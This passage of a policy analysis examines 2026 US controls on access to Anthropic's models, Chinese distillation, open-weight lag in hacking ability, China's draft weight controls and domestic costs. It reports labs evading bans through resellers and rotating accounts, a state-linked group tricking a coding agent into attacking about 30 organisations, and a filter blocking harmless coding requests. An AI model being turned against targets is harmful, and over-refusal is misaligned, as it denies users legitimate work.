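With the control, the group gets access through a reseller in month 1, so the gain is one month. If the provider also shuts out resellers, the group has to wait for the open-weight rival, and the gain rises to six months. A 10 percent chance that the group steals the weights in month 2 would cut the expected gain to 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6 months.

A group that wants to hide its questions from the provider needs a private copy, not an account. Blocking every account would delay this group by only one month, from month 5, when it could otherwise get the distilled copy, to month 6, when it could get the rival model.

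The control may also change when the rival arrives. Higher demand could speed up the rival's development, while having fewer answers to copy could slow it. The next table shows the gain in months under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Group that can use an account | Group that needs a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Resale works, rival arrives in month 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Resale blocked, rival arrives in month 6 | 6 | 1 |
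| Resale blocked, rival arrives in month 4 | 4 | −1 |
| Resale blocked, rival arrives in month 8 | 7 | 2 |

A negative gain means that the control has sped up the spread.

By this measure, the order of June 2026 achieved little. Commerce lifted it after 18 days, so it delayed ordinary foreign users of Fable 5 by at most that long. Anthropic's terms already excluded Chinese laboratories, and several were already evading that ban. For these laboratories, the order only added the threat of federal penalties against Anthropic.

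### How much do Chinese models owe to distillation?

Resellers and false accounts get past many identity checks, and some of their customers want model outputs in bulk. Three American security agencies made the broadest accusation of such extraction in September 2026. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

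The agencies describe an organised business in which the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, or went through resellers known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one path, their software switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case the provider had deliberately made them worse, a defence the agencies recommend.

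American companies had made similar complaints earlier in the year. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with three of these laboratories. OpenAI told a House committee in February that Chinese companies used "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. The White House made its own accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied such accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported.

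Large-scale distillation almost certainly took place, but it is much less clear how much it improved the Chinese models. The agencies called it the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how badly the companies wanted the data but not how much worse their models would have been without it.

The quantity of copied answers doesn't show how much they helped either. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of copied answers would be less than 0.1 percent of the total. But a developer can use a small set of very good answers late in training to teach a model to reason through a problem or use other software. The agencies say the companies wanted this kind of material.

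Some of the agencies' dates are also wrong or badly explained. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out, so these two models could only have contributed to later versions.

The accusation most relevant to the June order is that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had about 18 days to collect Fable 5's answers, three before the June shutdown and 15 after Anthropic restored the model. It could therefore have used them only in the last stages of training. If the agencies are right, a rival can acquire part of a model's ability within weeks. The shutdown also roughly halved the time Moonshot had to collect answers.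 That may be the order's clearest effect on a Chinese laboratory, although nobody has shown that more time would have made Kimi K3 better.

Distillation may pass on some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggested that this might explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at cyberattacks than the leading American models. That would make sense if the providers' safeguards block requests for attack code, because a laboratory cannot train on answers it never receives. But Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may instead have had less computing power or put less effort into this skill.

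A rival that stole a model's weights would have the whole model, and restricting who can have an account does nothing to prevent that. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Weights can also leak without espionage. Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and about a week later a copy was on a public file-sharing network. These cases show that theft and leaks can happen, but they are too few to show how likely either is for any particular model.

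### How far behind are open-weight models?

Withholding access usually delays a capability's spread no longer than it takes for an open-weight model to match it, since anyone can download such a model without an account. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in mid-2026. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

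The institute got these figures by matching each open model to an older closed model that performed similarly. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as working out how a program functions or breaking into a website. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

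The open models were further behind on the longer tests. In "The Last Ones", a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking in its own time. The institute gives these results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

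These estimates probably understate the delay for the newest abilities, because the institute can measure a lag only once an open model has caught up with a closed one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances in April 2026, but no open model in the comparison had matched them, so the average does not include their lead. The institute warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will repeat that jump. However, it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

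Kimi K3 was a harder test of the gap. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined it together shortly after its release. The table gives their main results (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

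| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws that the model used to run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The most serious result on ExploitBench is running code of the attacker's choice, which lets the attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, but it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

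The testers called these results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall rating is based only on ExploitBench, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would have got less from those models, so the gap between what a hacker could get from Kimi K3 and from a public American model was smaller than the one in the table.

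Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, as TechInformed reported. After that, anyone with enough hardware could run a model that can break into a small, badly defended company network once someone has given it initial access. The hardware requirement does limit who can run it. Stored at half a byte per parameter, a common way of shrinking a model, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and need at least 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips to hold them. A criminal group could rent that many, but few individuals own them.

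The results are hard to convert into a lag in months. Kimi K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and was still well behind the American leaders, so the lag for the most advanced hacking skills was already more than three months and still growing. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted in June that China would have a model that matched Mythos by the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. If he is right about the timing and the developer publishes the weights, the lag for those skills would be up to about eight months.

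The British tests of GLM-5.2, the most capable open model they covered, don't support the view of some American commentators that China had already caught up. Jamison (2026), for example, wrote in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that a Chinese model released in June might match Mythos on cybersecurity.

The lag also depends on which capability the government wants to withhold. If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code that prompted the June order, there was no lag for that skill, though there may have been one for capabilities that only Mythos 5 had.

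### Does denial create substitutes?

Many opponents of access controls argue that these controls are self-defeating because they encourage foreigners to build or buy alternatives. Jamison adds that such alternatives tend to last, and that AI companies need feedback from foreign users to improve their models.

GPS, the US military's satellite navigation system, is a common precedent. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately degraded the signal civilians received, so their positions could be off by about 100 metres. Users soon got around this by placing a receiver at a known location, where it could measure the error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard itself ran such a service while the military was degrading the signal.

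Building an alternative to GPS took much longer. The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, partly to keep Europe from depending on a foreign military's satellites. President Clinton ended the deliberate blurring of the civilian GPS signal the next year, but Europe went ahead because a later president could still degrade the signal or cut it off. Galileo's first services began in December 2016. China completed its own worldwide system, BeiDou, in 2020.

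The GPS case supports the argument that a government's power to deny a service can motivate others to build substitutes, even when the government isn't using that power. It is weaker evidence that denial was decisive. Europe and China also wanted the industry, the prestige and a military signal of their own, and might have built their systems anyway. The Soviet Union had started GLONASS during the Cold War, and didn't need evidence that American service was unreliable to do so. Galileo's first services came 17 years after it was proposed, so a substitute can also arrive far too late to help the people a control was meant to stop.

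AI customers can switch much faster because alternatives already exist. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point to three models that appeared soon after the June order. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, with a licence that lets any company run it on its own computers. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese lab Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

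Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been one, but the models could not have been. A model like GLM-5.2 takes months to plan, train and test, so Z.ai must have started it well before the order, for other reasons. Rio's developers could work faster because they adapted an existing model, but two days is still very little time. The order could, however, have changed how many customers wanted these models by mid-June and how their makers described them.

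Even the evidence of new demand is hard to interpret. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser published that figure on 1 July, so nearly all of the growth came before the order. Price could explain much of the growth. The British institute estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

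The models of June 2026 are not evidence that denial led to new development, because a model begun in response would probably take months to appear. For the same reason, it is too early to reject the claim. To show that it is true, someone would need to find projects that started after June, or budgets that grew because of the order, and compare them with what developers were already planning.

The longer history of chip controls presents the same difficulty. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that years of restrictions on chips pushed China to build cheaper, more self-sufficient AI, and that the gap narrowed as a result. The gap did narrow, but it might have narrowed faster if Chinese laboratories had been free to buy the best chips. They also note that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington allowed some sales. This suggests that China would pursue its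 own chips with or without American controls, so the controls may not have caused that effort and lifting them may not end it.

### The case for withholding access

Defenders of restriction can point to the scarcity of computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data in which the United States had about three quarters of the world's performance in large clusters of AI chips and China had about 15 percent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Far fewer suppliers could therefore undermine a control on AI models than could undermine the encryption controls of the 1990s, when one competent programmer anywhere could write a strong encryption program. Today hardly any country outside the United States and China could build a model near the frontier.

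People also smuggle chips, which they would have little reason to do if substitutes were as good. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He rightly cites it as evidence that people evade controls, but it also shows that the controls withheld something buyers valued.

A provider can also monitor a hosted model and withdraw it, which a developer cannot do once it has published the weights. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in September 2025 in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic could see the campaign because the model ran on its servers, and nobody would have had the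 same view if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

The same case shows the limits of a nationality rule. Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but the group gained access anyway. Monitoring how the account holders used the model exposed the group.

Gomes's main objection to restriction is that if a government cuts people off without giving them a supervised alternative, some will move to open-weight models or unofficial resellers, where nobody checks what they do. He cites a 2025 survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity managers suspected or knew that staff at their organisations were using forbidden public AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore such bans at work, but it doesn't measure how many would turn to riskier tools after an export control. Spy agencies and criminal groups have a further reason to switch, since it lets them escape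 the provider's monitoring.

The most persuasive argument for restriction is that even a short delay can give defenders time to find and repair software flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Once a flaw is repaired, it is no longer dangerous. A delay did not help in this way with encryption, because the NSA could not use a few extra months to make foreign messages permanently readable. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If the makers of those programs have the model four to seven months before an open-weight equivalent appears, they can repair many of the flaws that the equivalent would find.

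How much defenders gain from a delay depends on how quickly fixes reach users. The software's maker has to confirm the flaw and write a fix, and then millions of organisations have to install it. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them, and they note that the AI-run attacks seen so far used familiar weaknesses such as outdated software. Organisations that take a year to install a fix would still be exposed after a six-month delay.

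Defenders also need to keep access to the model while attackers lack it. The June order did not meet this condition for its first two weeks, because Anthropic also switched off Mythos 5 for the defenders in Project Glasswing. A control that cut off attackers but left defenders at home and abroad with access could turn a delay of a few months into a lasting improvement in security. Such a control would be much narrower than an order covering every foreign person.

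### China's draft controls on model weights

The length of any delay depends heavily on whether Chinese companies keep publishing their best models. On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls of their own. Their *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computer clusters for training. The ministries accepted public comments until 15 November.

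One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect at once. Until the ministries adopt the final list, an exporter must register before sending a listed technology abroad. The requirement applies when a company sells ownership of the technology to a foreigner, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. It also covers exports that were already under way. The exporter must report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

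The concern about foreign control probably reflects the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. Its maker moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Meta, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a magazine article on the draft. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026.

The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model if its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's ten most capable models. The former American export-control entry for model weights, 4E091, used the same calculation threshold. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed the parameter threshold. Companies would need permission to export restricted technology and could not export prohibited technology at all.

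Despite these thresholds, the draft makes generous exceptions for open models. The ministries exclude technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so the published weights of Kimi K3 would stay outside the controls. A company that wants to publish a new model would get an automatic licence and could go ahead almost as soon as it reported the export, according to the ministry spokesperson quoted in the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026).

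The ministry's view of hosted models is also the opposite of the one Commerce took in June. Foreigners could keep using restricted Chinese models through an app, a website or an API, because the technology itself would not leave China. Installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but the terms would be easier if the Chinese company ran the model on its own cloud there.

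For now, the draft does little to reduce what foreigners can get. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a state-media commentary, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. The commentary is sympathetic to the government, but its account fits the text of the rules.

The draft could matter more for the hacking skills that worried American officials. The ministries propose to prohibit exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and to restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. If they apply these rules to a general-purpose model that is good at both, they could keep its weights in China. The registration system would give them notice before the company published anything. In July, before the draft appeared, three ChinaTalk writers put the chance that a Chinese equivalent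 of Mythos would go straight to open release at 20, 35 and 45 percent.

If Beijing did hold back such a model, the route that many American calculations treat as the fastest would close. Withholding a hosted American model could then delay the capability's spread by considerably more than the four to seven months that the British institute measured, with the length of the delay depending on resellers and distillation. But the Chinese government would have its own model from the start, so the longer delay would affect criminals and smaller states, not China, the rival that American officials fear most.

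## What does restricting access to AI models cost users at home?

Americans lost access to two new models for two to three weeks in the shutdown of June 2026, and nobody seems to have measured how much this harmed them. Most users could switch to a slightly older model the same evening. Under a lasting ban on foreign users, citizens would have to prove their status, and foreign engineers working lawfully in the United States would lose the models. Their employers would have to work around that loss of access, and providers would lose income from abroad.

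### Who lost access, and for how long

Anthropic switched Fable 5 off three days after it went on sale and kept it off for 18 full days, or 19 by the count in McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026). Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud may have waited longer, because Anthropic reopened its own services first and promised to reconnect the others "as quickly as possible". Distribution partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's stock-market filing.

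Mythos 5 had never been open to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it on 26 June. Bove thought both models were back with their respective users by 1 July. But Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working with officials to widen access to other partners at home and abroad, so some of those partners probably waited longer.

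| Who | What they lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| People and companies using Anthropic's own services | Fable 5 | 18 days |
| Customers of the three cloud platforms | Fable 5 | 18 days or more |
| The first American organisations to get Mythos 5 back | Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| Other Mythos 5 partners, American and foreign | Mythos 5 | Probably 18 days or more |

The order did not restrict Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, the obvious substitute for Fable 5. Opus cost half as much, at $25 per million output tokens compared with $50 for Fable 5. For 18 days, ordinary users therefore lost only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus, a much smaller loss than having no AI model at all.

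Companies that had already built Fable 5 into their products had more trouble. Vercel, which lets programmers use many models through one service, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and told them it didn't know "if or when" access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Legion, the legal-software company that sued, was in the same position. If Fable 5 had been on sale for a year instead of three days, many more companies would have built it into their products.

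The order has ended, but it still affects users because Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes it to Opus 4.8, so programmers who pay for the better model sometimes get the older one. Anthropic hasn't published how often this happens. The order was aimed at foreigners but left Americans with a slightly worse product, as export rules did with 40-bit browsers in the 1990s.

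### What security researchers said they lost

The best-known complaint from users is the open letter that security experts sent on the Sunday after the shutdown. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the group. Bracy counted nearly 80 signatories in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, and SC Media later reported more than 100. The signatories asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the restrictions and to assess AI risks openly and scientifically in future. They wrote that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it (Cybersecurity Dive).

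The letter's two main arguments are in tension. The signatories said that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but not uniquely so, since people use several others for security audits every day. If that is right, a defender who lost Fable 5 could switch to another model and lose little. The complaint is stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at this work than any other model. But only selected partners had access to it, and none of them seems to have published a count of the flaws it would have found or fixed in those weeks.

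Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders obey access rules and attackers don't, so a restriction favors attackers even if both sides had the same tools before. His argument is plausible for a shutdown that covers everyone. It applies less to a ban that leaves American defenders with access, although they would still lose the help of foreign colleagues.

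Neither Lutnick nor Cairncross appears to have answered the letter publicly, though officials defended the order. A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark that Bracy quotes, that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. David Sacks called the problem serious but easy to resolve and said the next move was Anthropic's. Both remarks are about who was to blame for the order, not what defenders lost. Two weeks later, Commerce partly met the complaint by letting American organisations have Mythos 5 before it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

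### Foreign engineers and the people who work with them

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported, though probably not those with green cards. Anthropic hasn't said how many people the order affected.

An AI company's engineers need access to a model to test and repair it, but the ban also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before its release. Any foreign persons among them would have lost lawful access to the model just as officials were demanding a better safeguard. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5, but only after 14 days.

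Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that a lasting ban on foreign nationals would shut most of the leading laboratories' engineers out of their own best models. They write that the foreign-born share of technical staff at these laboratories is as high as 70 percent. Citing the research group MacroPolo, they also write that over two-thirds of America's leading AI researchers trained abroad.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. An American citizen born in India is foreign-born but isn't a foreign person under the EAR, and neither is a Chinese researcher with a green card. "Trained abroad" describes a different group, which includes Americans who studied in Britain and excludes foreigners who took all their degrees in the United States. The 70 percent is also the top of a range, and the article gives no year or method for either number. If 70 percent of a laboratory's engineers were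 foreign-born and, hypothetically, half of those were citizens or permanent residents, the ban would cover 35 percent of the engineers, which is still enough to disrupt the work. The actual share would have to come from the companies' personnel records, which they haven't published.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued that the deemed-export rule made it impossible for Anthropic to comply. Its better argument was that customers signed up with little more than an e-mail address and a form that never asked their nationality, so Anthropic had no immigration papers for them. It also argued that nobody can use location to block a foreign-born engineer in a San Francisco office, but an employer can check its engineers' immigration papers instead, and chip companies have sorted staff by nationality for decades.

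Companies that only use AI would face problems when some members of a team need a licence to use a model and others don't. If a software team of ten shares one coding assistant and includes two engineers on work visas, the employer could give those two a weaker model, apply for licences, or move all ten to a model that the rule doesn't cover. A weaker model would slow the two engineers down for reasons unrelated to their work. Getting licences could take weeks, since a deemed-export licence took about 40 days in 2007. Moving the whole team is simplest, but the eight people who may lawfully use the better model would lose it too. No employer had to choose in June 2026, because the models were off for everybody, so there is no record of which option companies would pick.

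### The search for a measured loss

No company, agency or researcher appears to have published an estimate of how much work, sales or security was lost because of the shutdown. The closest thing to an official statement is in Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, where the company warns that actions like the June order could cause "significant reputational harm". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) also quotes a line about possible "material revenue losses", but that line refers to the events of February, when the President told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, not to the shutdown. Because a prospectus has to list what might go wrong, its warnings are weak evidence that any harm has occurred.

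FutureSearch tried to estimate the effect in *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026). It updated a full financial model of Anthropic six days into the ban and compared it with the version from before.

| Forecast | Before the ban | During the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate of revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of a share sale before 21 May 2027 | 88% | 78% |
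| Low-end value of the company 90 days after the sale | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The forecaster expected no lasting loss of revenue, because the company's fastest-growing product, a coding tool, ran on models that the order didn't affect. The damage came from the risk of something worse. After Commerce lifted the order, the low-end value recovered to about $720 billion, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than forecast during the ban. These are one forecaster's judgements, not measurements, but they fit the other evidence that briefly losing a new product did little financial harm.

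### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023 is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. The Italian data protection authority imposed the block on 1 April over privacy concerns, and it lasted until late April. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used it to estimate what programmers lose when a government suddenly withdraws an AI tool.

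They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in neighbouring countries:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (neighbours after − neighbours before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries alike, such as the approach of Easter. The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Opponents of AI bans could easily quote that number, but the economists have since replaced the paper. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied more than four times as many programmers and found no significant fall in output overall.

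| | First version, April 2023 | Replacement, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure | Whether someone released a version of a program that day | Whether someone did any productive work on the site that day |
| Main result | Releases about 50% less likely, among programmers who listed an organisation | No significant change overall; about 8% more likely among newer users |
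| Timing | First two working days, with no significant effect in the next three | First four working days, with the newer users' gain peaking after two |

The 50 percent fall in releases is a fragile finding because it is based on small numbers. On an average day, only 2.4 percent of programmers with a listed organisation released anything. The Italian sample had roughly 960 such programmers, so the fall amounts to about 12 releases a day instead of 23. Three broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for programmers without a listed organisation.

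The replacement did find one loss. The daily chance that an Italian programmer closed an issue (a reported fault or request) fell by 0.45 percentage points, almost a third of the 1.4 percent average. The loss was mostly among experienced users. Newer users got more done without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been wasting time on wrong answers they couldn't recognise, and they cite a test in which ChatGPT got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong. They admit that ChatGPT may also just have distracted beginners.

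In both versions of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians quickly looked for ways round the block. In the first version, the index of Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a connection seem to come from another country, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day and by 21 on average over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by a little under 10 percent. They couldn't tell whether the programmers in their sample were the ones doing this.

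The result for beginners probably no longer holds, because it depends on a model that was wrong about half the time. Fable 5 scored 95 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Programmers in 2026 also hand whole tasks to AI models, so losing all of them for a month would almost certainly cut output. But programmers didn't lose all of them in June 2026, or earlier in Italy, where they kept GitHub's AI assistant and other chatbots. The finding that carries over best is that people cope with a short loss of one product when they have close substitutes. VPNs would help against a location check, but not when the provider has switched the model off everywhere.

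### What identity checks would add

To obey a lasting ban on access by foreign persons without shutting down, a provider would have to check every user, including Americans, because it couldn't otherwise tell who was a foreign person. No provider has published figures on how much these checks would burden its users, so we can only estimate it roughly.

Proving citizenship would take users a lot of time in total, even if each spent only a few minutes on it. If 100 million lawful users each spent five minutes photographing a document and their own face, they would together spend 8.3 million hours, or about 4,000 working years. Both the number of users and the five minutes are hypothetical, though five minutes is a low estimate for anyone who has to look for a passport first. Americans without a passport would need other proof of citizenship.

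Refusals would be a heavier burden, but on fewer people. In the example two sections earlier, a check that wrongly refused 2 percent of lawful accounts turned away 198,000 of them. A newly naturalised citizen with only a foreign passport to hand, a refugee or a permanent resident waiting for a replacement card may use the models under the EAR, but each is more likely to fail the check than a US-born citizen with a current passport. A refused student might lose a week waiting for an appeal, and a lawyer or programmer with a deadline might switch to a competitor that asks for less information.

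A provider, or the contractor that runs its checks, would also handle, and might store, images of millions of passports and faces. These are valuable to thieves, and their owners can't change them as they would a password. The provider could delete the images after each check, but it would then have less to show government officials who asked how it had sorted its users.

The loss of anonymity may matter more than the risk of theft. People ask AI models about illnesses, debts, their marriages and their employers' misconduct. Anthropic already kept customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5 to detect misuse, and acknowledged that this was a real drawback with customers. Those records would be far more useful to a court, an investigator or a thief if they were linked to a verified name. Some people would stop asking such questions, and this effect is the hardest to measure because there is no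 record of the questions they don't ask.

Defenders of identity checks can point out that banks have long demanded identity documents and that people put up with it. The R Street Institute replies that the banking rules come from a statute against money laundering that doesn't apply to AI companies, but Congress could pass another statute that does. A better reply is that a bank needs to know whose money it holds, while an AI provider can answer a question about tax or Python without knowing who asked.

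### Foreign income and foreign trust

About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney. The company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, judging by the sums it attributed to customers who broke its rules. If the foreign share stayed the same, foreign customers were paying about $40 million a day, or nearly $15 billion a year. Anthropic would lose roughly that much if a ban covered all its models and every customer abroad. A ban on two models would cost it much less, because many foreign customers would switch to Opus.

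Americans would bear some of that loss. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so a provider with fewer customers has to charge each of them more, spend less on the next model or accept a lower profit. Anthropic describes a narrower version of this problem in its prospectus, warning that new rules on customers linked to China could shrink its market and require it to build access controls (Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*).

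Critics of the order say it also did slower damage by making foreigners less willing to rely on American AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe a loss of trust that "will be difficult to repair". Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a wake-up call and warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be cut off overnight. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that British companies had been testing the model and British hospitals had been piloting it. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy in their contracts.

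These statements are good evidence that politicians and academics were alarmed, but they don't show that customers left. Some of the policies that people cite alongside them can't be results of the order. According to Bracy, Canada published its plan for more independence in AI the week before the order, and the European Commission proposed its own package earlier in June. Almost all the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter also came before the order. In China, where Anthropic already refuses to sell, the black market for Claude was growing rapidly in October.

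Anthropic's sales figures don't yet show whether foreign customers lost trust after the order. The foreign share it reported is for 2025, before the order, and no later breakdown by country seems to be public. Even steady sales wouldn't prove that customers still trusted Washington. Nearly all the leading models are American or Chinese, so a German company that no longer trusts Washington may keep paying Anthropic because it trusts Beijing less. Governments and hospitals also sign contracts that run for years, so if they lost trust in June 2026, the first sign may come when they decide whether to renew.

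## Can access be restricted at lower cost?

A government could probably keep dangerous abilities from particular users at much lower cost than the June order by restricting only certain customers or functions. The Commerce Department has already restricted encryption and tools for breaking into computers this way. Its rules spared most users a nationality check, but there is little evidence of how often they kept the tools from the people officials feared.

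### How the encryption licence exception works

American companies can export encryption under a standing permission called License Exception ENC, which took its present broad form in January 2000. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* sets out the current procedure:

1. The company classifies its product. It can ship an ordinary product at once and list it in a yearly report. It must submit more sensitive ones for review, such as programmers' toolkits, equipment for large networks, unpublished source code and tools for breaking into networks.
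2. For a review, the company answers a technical questionnaire, which goes to BIS and to a coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters. BIS can stop the clock to ask questions. If 30 days pass and BIS has not objected, the company may start exporting. It can ship most products to a list of favoured countries without waiting.
3. The company can then sell to private buyers in most of the world without a licence for each sale. The permission excludes embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.
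4. Twice a year, the company reports who received its most sensitive products. It doesn't have to report free, anonymous downloads.
5. The company still needs a licence to sell some of these products to governments outside the favoured countries. For large network equipment, this applies only to agencies that BIS considers more sensitive.

The review mainly gives officials information. In the January 2000 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration wrote that the review's purpose was to classify products and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". A company needs a new review if it changes how a product encrypts, but not if it issues a patch or changes the product's name. In 2010, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* dropped the requirements to wait 30 days and report sales for less sensitive products.

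The exception also lets an American company share controlled encryption with its foreign staff, including contractors and interns, without review. The June order, by contrast, barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from accessing the company's models.

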